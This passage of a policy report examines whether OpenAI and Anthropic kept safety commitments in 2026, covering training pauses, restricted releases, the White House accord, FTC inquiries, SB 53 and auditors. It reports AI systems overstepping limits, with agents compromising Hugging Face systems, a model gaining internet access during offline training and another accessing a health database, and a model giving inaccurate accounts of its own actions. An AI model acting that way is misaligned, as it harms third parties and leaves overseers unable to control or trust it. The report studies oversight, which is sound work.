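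The dispute was still going on in November. In August a judge in California struck down one of the two orders against Anthropic as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as the blog Popular AI notes in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other order by two votes to one. Anthropic challenged that decision, but contractors that relied on its models still faced legal risk in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

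Refusing also had some benefits for Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that many of the thousands of people it tried to recruit joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. A public stand on principle helps a company compete for scarce researchers, though it would be hard to show that Anthropic gained as much as it lost.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

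In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It gave access only to a few dozen organisations, to find and repair such flaws. Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release, though it still planned to charge those organisations for heavy use. It set no end date for the restriction and did not plan to release this version to everyone, but it hoped to sell models of similar ability widely once it had better safeguards.

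No promise required Anthropic to restrict the model. Anthropic said it did so because of the model's cyber abilities, not because of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders could see that the model was not on general sale, but only Anthropic knew how much revenue it was giving up. The company also had selfish reasons for caution, since a major attack using its newest model would have been a disaster for it.

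By August both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A restricted release lets a company earn money and publicity from a model while working on safeguards, so the company gives up much less than it would by stopping work.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model receives rewards for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer.

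OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites expert estimates that investigating the July incident that helped prompt the pause used $4–15 million worth of computing power. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, and it leaves out the delay to new models, which was probably the larger loss. New monitoring also required ongoing computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

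A published commitment called for some of this restraint. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level of danger, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached that level for cyberattacks. The company said it would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

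The other trigger was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Astra was not involved. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. The incident would therefore probably have led to some kind of pause even without the framework. The framework better explains why OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra, and why it did so before it was sure Astra was dangerous.

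OpenAI announced its two-week pause in training on 18 August, after the pause had ended. Nobody outside the company could confirm which training had stopped, or for how long.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. That was 25 days after its first warning. The company released Astra in early September and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

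### OpenAI's wider pause in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, although it was meant to work offline. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August because it also covered models that OpenAI's staff were running for research.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. It also decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

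OpenAI presented this pause as a response to the incident and did not say that any published threshold had required it. But in August it had promised that staff would be expected to pause an activity if its monitors raised an alert of the highest priority and staff could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September the alert came after 15 minutes, but the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the highest priority, OpenAI missed its new standard by about two hours within five weeks of announcing it. It then accepted an 11-day pause that no such standard required.

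### Anthropic's halt to some tests and training

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require one. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, a narrower pause than OpenAI's.

Anthropic later also delayed a stage of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so that it could strengthen security. In November it reported temporarily suspending some tests that gave models internet access. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article that draws on Axios' reporting, describes both measures. The pretraining delay could have been expensive, because everything that follows pretraining has to wait,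 but Anthropic did not say how long it lasted.

Anthropic's rewritten policy did not require these steps, which followed a series of incidents in which models from several companies, including Anthropic, had reached systems outside their tests. No outsider could verify the pauses or the decision to end them. Stopping an evaluation is also ambiguous as restraint, because it removes the danger of the test but leaves the company knowing less about what its model can do, and the companies had promised governments that they would test models before release.

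### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September 2026, a month before its planned launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar for staying within the limits users set or for reporting what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. It was not the model involved in the September incident.

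The framework's danger levels don't clearly cover these faults. The decision follows more closely from OpenAI's statement in August that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. That statement was six weeks old and set no numerical threshold, so OpenAI could have released the model without clearly breaking its promise.

Ordinary commercial judgement may also have played a large part. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. But GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up on difficult tasks, which customers would have valued. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying system while it investigated why the model's behaviour had become worse.

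OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. If it replaced the cancelled model, customers waited only 17 to 47 days longer, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have launched.

The public could see that OpenAI had not released Astra 6.1, but only OpenAI had run the tests and interpreted the results. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The objection would apply equally if OpenAI had released the model, since the public would still have depended on the company's judgement.

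### How much outsiders were told, and how late

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If the new safeguards had been too weak, nobody outside the company could have objected before training restarted. On 22 October, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs.

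The company's record on notifying others was uneven. In August it voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But it was late in telling the Australian government that one of its experimental models had accessed an Australian health database.

A notice to a government takes a few hours of staff time, whereas a training pause delays a company's most valuable products. If only money and time mattered, OpenAI should have found the notice much easier. The difficulty was more likely embarrassment and possible legal trouble. The news for Australia made OpenAI look careless, unlike the news for the White House, which made it look careful. Forecasts of whether a company will disclose an incident should therefore consider how bad the disclosure will look as well as how much work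 it takes.

OpenAI described its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on 18 November, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company wrote that its internal safety group and a board committee may review its decisions, but it did not promise that an outsider would approve the end of a pause.

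### Promises, incidents and self-interest compared

| Restraint | What the company gave up | How long | Promise that called for it | Trigger | Who could check | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A contract worth up to $200 million, and sales through defence contractors | Since early 2026 | Its own terms of use | The Pentagon's demand | Courts | Exclusion upheld in September; Anthropic is challenging it |
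| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Revenue from a general release | No end date | None | Test results | The public, in part | No general release of this version planned |
| OpenAI's August pause | Training of its latest models | Two weeks; longer for some runs | Preparedness Framework, for Astra | July incident and Astra's test results | Nobody outside | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | No specific threshold cited | September incident | Nobody outside | Ended on 1 October |
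| Anthropic halts some tests and training | Cyber tests, riskier training and an on-time start to a pretraining stage | Several weeks for the training; otherwise not stated | None | Incidents during tests | Nobody outside | No general halt |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch | 17–47 days, until GPT-6.2 Astra | A general promise about alignment | Test results | The public, but not the reasons | Successor released on 17 November |

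Incidents best explain the timing of the training pauses. OpenAI had trained powerful models under its framework for years without a pause of this kind, then paused twice within three months of the Hugging Face incident. The incidents also made it riskier to continue, because a company that kept training with inadequate security could face lawsuits, new laws and another attack by its own models. For a similar reason, NATO members raised defense spending after Russia invaded Ukraine.

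The evidence that voluntary commitments predict costly compliance comes mainly from OpenAI's handling of Astra and Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon. OpenAI had written down in advance what it would do about a Critical model, and it acted while it was still uncertain whether Astra was one. It could have protected its launch by insisting on firmer evidence first. It also didn't invoke the exception it had written for cases where rivals were careless in either of its posts about Astra. Anthropic's refusal is even harder to explain by self-interest, since the company faced a severe penalty for keeping its limits and none for dropping them. The record doesn't show whether it refused because it had set those limits publicly or because its leaders would have objected to the uses anyway.

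The view that rivals and enforcement decide whether companies keep their commitments fits the events of 2026 only in part. It would not have predicted Anthropic's refusal, especially as OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days. OpenAI's August pause also went ahead without a matching promise from Anthropic. But the view concerns larger losses than a two-week pause causes. A company three months ahead of a rival that never slowed down would still be about two months ahead after both of OpenAI's pauses, which totaled 25 days. A company can bear such a loss alone, and in 2026 OpenAI's main rival was also holding back some work.

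OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the study of the White House commitments, and they account for every case of restraint in the table. A good record on promises that were easy to keep would therefore have identified the companies that later showed restraint. But these two companies also built the models that made restraint necessary. A low-scoring company without such a model had nothing comparable to hold back, so these cases can't show that it would have behaved worse.

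### What the published texts could have predicted

Seven days after Anthropic's weakened promise to pause took effect, the Pentagon barred the company's products because Anthropic would not give up a different limit. Later that year, Anthropic paused training even though its new policy did not require it to. OpenAI announced its August pause on the same day it said it was rewriting its framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Both companies showed more restraint than their policies alone would have suggested.

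The texts may still have predictive value. A clear published rule called for restraint in perhaps two of the six cases, but companies held back in all six, so these cases can't show how often companies hold back when a rule applies or when none does. Suppose that companies made 100 important decisions about their models in a year. A rule called for restraint in four of them, and the companies held back in two of those four. They also held back in four of the other 96. Only a third of the restraint would then have followed from a rule, yet companies would have held back 50% of the time when a rule applied and about 4% of the time when none did. To calculate the real rates, researchers would also need a list of the occasions when companies went ahead, and companies rarely publish those.

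The clauses that companies weakened also concerned a much larger sacrifice than any they made in 2026. Karnofsky estimates that Anthropic's old text might have required a pause of years. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days and ended when engineers had strengthened its security. These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop for a few weeks to fix a problem it knows how to fix, but weak evidence of what it would do about a problem with no known solution, where stopping would mean falling behind permanently.

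Amodei has claimed that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December, and replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. The six cases fit Mowshowitz's description better, though the loss of the Pentagon's business gives Amodei's claim some support.

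By late November OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing larger sacrifices, including keeping future models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Exame reports that employees of both companies described unreleased models as more capable than any on the market and harder to control. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them. Neither company had committed to stopping, and OpenAI released another version of GPT-6.2 on 23 November.

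## Laws, auditors and deadlines behind AI companies' promises

For most of the period since 2023, an AI company that broke a safety promise risked little more than bad press. By late 2026, regulators had legal powers over some of these promises, and the leading American developers had agreed to hire auditors. People disagree about whether such checks make a company more likely to keep a promise when doing so conflicts with its interests. Supporters argue that companies now face inspections and penalties that did not exist before. Critics reply that the companies still choose their own inspectors and write most of the rules.

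### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The accord is only 308 words long, according to the news site KSL. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

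Each signatory made four commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

- to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- to empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
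- to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- to give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the wording about hacking followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. The White House announced no penalty for companies that ignore the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency best placed to act on a broken promise.

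Most of this is easy for companies that already employ safety teams and outside testers. Fixing what the auditor finds is harder, because a serious fault might take months to repair. But the accord sets no time limit and does not require the company to hold back the model in the meantime. None of the four commitments would clearly have required pauses like the ones OpenAI made in August and September.

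Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser, complained to the Associated Press that the accord lacks the guidelines on tests and transparency reports found in the 2023 commitments. Those commitments were also imprecise, which is why Wang and colleagues had trouble scoring them, but their signatories did promise to publish something. None of the accord's four commitments includes publishing an auditor's findings.

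### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December members of the White House's AI task force met the six companies and set dates. CNA quotes much of the White House statement, which is worded more firmly for some steps than for others.

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
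| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | "Committed to" |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim to" |

A company whose board committee first meets in March could therefore say that it broke no promise. NATO's 2014 promise to "aim to move towards" 2% was similarly open to argument. The hedged wording matters here because the committee is supposed to judge whether the company has complied with everything else. The company may have hedged only because outside directors are hard to assemble at short notice.

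The firmer promises are easy to keep. A company can meet the deadline for announcing a process by publishing a plan as late as December 31. It can meet the deadline for minimum standards by adopting weak standards, because the accord leaves the signatories to develop them among themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

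Deadlines still make failure easier to see. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called the accord "nonbinding", but a company with no auditor on 1 January will struggle to blame ambiguous wording. Hiring an auditor, however, costs a leading developer very little compared with delaying a model, so even if all six companies meet every deadline, that will be weak evidence of what they would do after a bad audit.

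### How deception law reaches a voluntary promise

American companies can generally choose what to promise, but they may not deceive their customers. To win a deception case, the FTC, which enforces this rule, has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead people acting reasonably and mattered to their choices. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reports the argument that the accord's signatories exposed themselves to this law by making their commitments public.

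Breaking a promise isn't automatically deceptive. If a company announces that it will hire an auditor, means it, and then changes its mind, what it said about its intentions was still true at the time. The FTC would have a much stronger case if the company kept telling customers that an auditor checked its models after the auditor had left. The FTC would also need to show that the claim mattered to customers, and many people who pay for a chatbot have probably never heard of the accord.

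Enforcement usually takes years and has two stages. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so it seeks an order forbidding the conduct and can then seek penalties if the company breaches the order. In 2012 it placed Facebook under such an order after accusing it of breaking its privacy promises. Seven years later, in 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion to settle a claim that it had violated the order. By contrast, David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between generations of AI models "is measured in weeks".

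The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord's signing, that it was investigating AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites a New York Post report that the investigation had already been under way for months, so the agency can't have opened it to enforce the accord. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC asked for marketing materials and records of safety incidents and safeguards. These documents would let its lawyers compare what each company told the public with what it did.

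On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company. But Anthropic warned investors, in its application to sell shares to the public, that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. When a company sells shares, securities law also lets investors sue it over misleading statements about safety.

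States and private plaintiffs can sue without waiting for the FTC. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball reports that the suit is based on California's computer-fraud law. Such cases make harm expensive for a company whether or not it had promised to prevent it, so they may encourage caution without making the promise more binding.

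The Cato Institute thinks the accord usefully combines flexibility with the threat of enforcement, but objects that nobody has defined "robust" controls or the punishment for failing to have them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House task force, which could help him notice a breach but also gives the administration wide discretion over whom to pursue. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing its terms, a company might reasonably worry more about displeasing the government than about breaking the accord.

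### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates safety frameworks much more directly than deception law does. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation without showing that any customer was misled.

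SB 53 ties a company's hands in the sense used earlier, but the company can rewrite the text that binds it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It doesn't have to give notice beforehand or get anyone's consent. The fine is also small. A $1 million fine would remove less than 1% of the $150 million that the company in the earlier example stood to gain by skipping a safety test, so any real deterrent would have to come from the embarrassment of losing in court.

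New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. A legal duty to be audited is harder to escape than a promise in a company's own policy, because the company can't delete the law.

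These state laws could be short-lived. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. An order can't repeal a state's law, but the federal government can challenge the law in court, and Congress could override it.

The European Union has far stronger powers. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

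Developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice in Europe and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission then concentrates on whether they follow the code. A company that declines to sign is still bound by the Act but must show compliance another way.

### The complaint against OpenAI under SB 53

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project became the first to publicly accuse a company of breaking it. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that, on the critics' reading described earlier, the company's framework required. If that reading is right, the release was illegal, whereas before SB 53 it would only have broken a promise.

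OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and defended its narrower reading of the framework's ambiguous wording. Only the attorney general can bring a case under this part of SB 53, and his office would not say whether it was investigating. The complaint has led to no known penalty or court ruling.

The dispute is about who decides what an unclear framework means. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a published framework isn't a contract, and SB 53 has no rule about whose reading prevails. If a company's own later explanation settled the meaning, the company could escape its duty whenever its drafting was loose, but reading unclear language against the company would punish honest drafting mistakes. A court decision would help even if OpenAI won, because other companies would learn how carefully they had to write their frameworks.

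### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch training and internal use as they happen, whereas an ordinary tester sees a model only when the company hands it over. Such an evaluator might have been able to confirm which training OpenAI stopped in August, which nobody outside the company could do at the time.

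In October OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, and Anthropic said that it was bringing evaluators in. In the replies KSL published, neither company said what the evaluators would see, who would pay them or what they could publish. METR and Redwood had already reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a trial, but they hadn't verified the repairs the company said it had made. Giving evaluators access to find problems is therefore of limited use unless they also have the right to return and check the repairs.

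An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested this in an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

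The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI model is safe. But under the accord, companies still pick their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might test controls it helped design, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its report. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her examples are realistic. The Cato Institute welcomes the companies' freedom to choose their auditors because it expects a government licensing scheme to be rigid. A fund financed by all the signatories could assign auditors without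 licensing, but nobody has announced one.

The right to publish matters most when a company and its evaluator disagree. If the evaluator needs the company's permission to publish, the company can stop it from warning customers or the government. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full report might describe a flaw that attackers could use. A contract could let the company delay the release of such details for a fixed period but not suppress the overall verdict.

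The FTC's investigation also covers METR, an evaluator that both Anthropic and OpenAI have used to analyse incidents. METR's records could help investigators establish what happened in those incidents. But if evaluators expect a subpoena after every report, some may write less down or decline the work.

### Employees who report a breach

Employees often know about a broken promise before any auditor does. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Whether employees take such concerns to a regulator depends partly on what might happen to them afterwards.

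SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law requires a company to comply with its own framework, so an employee who sees the company break it can report that as a breach of the law.

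The protection may not cover an engineer who doesn't work on safety, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities. Neither law gives similar protection to someone who posts the evidence online.

In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The two accounts don't establish whether the researchers had tried to report a breach, so the case can't be counted as retaliation. It may still discourage other employees from reporting breaches, because evidence of a broken safety promise is nearly always sensitive. Employees who can't tell which disclosures are lawful will probably keep quiet.

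### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

If a company can be punished for breaking a clear promise, it has a reason to word its promises vaguely. Suppose a company would gain $150 million by skipping a test it had promised to run, and would pay $200 million if a court found that it had broken the promise. If the promise is clear enough that the company would have a 90% chance of losing in court, the expected penalty is $180 million, so the company does better to run the test. If vaguer wording cuts that chance to 40%, the expected penalty falls to $80 million, and the company does better to skip it. With a 40% chance of losing, the penalty would have to exceed $375 million to deter the company from skipping the test.

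Companies sometimes draft this way. Moderna escaped its patent pledge partly through a standard disclaimer, and OpenAI relied on ambiguity when it replied to the SB 53 complaint. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The separation could limit Anthropic's legal duty to the compliance framework and leave the company freer to change its more ambitious promises. It could also be a sensible way to keep a legal filing apart from a policy that goes further than the law requires.

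The timing of other changes is evidence against liability as the main cause. The 2023 promises were already vague, even though breaking them carried no specific penalty. Google DeepMind softened its commitment to pause in February 2025 and OpenAI added its exception for careless rivals that April, months before California's governor signed SB 53. The EU had already passed the AI Act, so the companies' lawyers may have been preparing for future liability, but both companies tied the new conditions to what other developers do. Anthropic also mainly cited rivals and the difficulty of measuring danger when it weakened its own promise in 2026.

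California's fines are too small to give a large company much financial reason to rewrite its framework. The EU's fines are large enough, but the EU relies less on what companies choose to promise. Signatories to its code must define in advance, in measurable terms where possible, which levels of risk they would not accept, so a general statement of good intentions is not enough. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, citing legal uncertainties for model developers.

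Short and Toffel found that factories kept more of their commitments under close inspection but fewer when they had made them under an explicit threat. If AI companies respond the same way, evaluators with lasting access may improve compliance more than larger fines would, and a company would gain less from vague wording if the people checking its work could publish what they saw.
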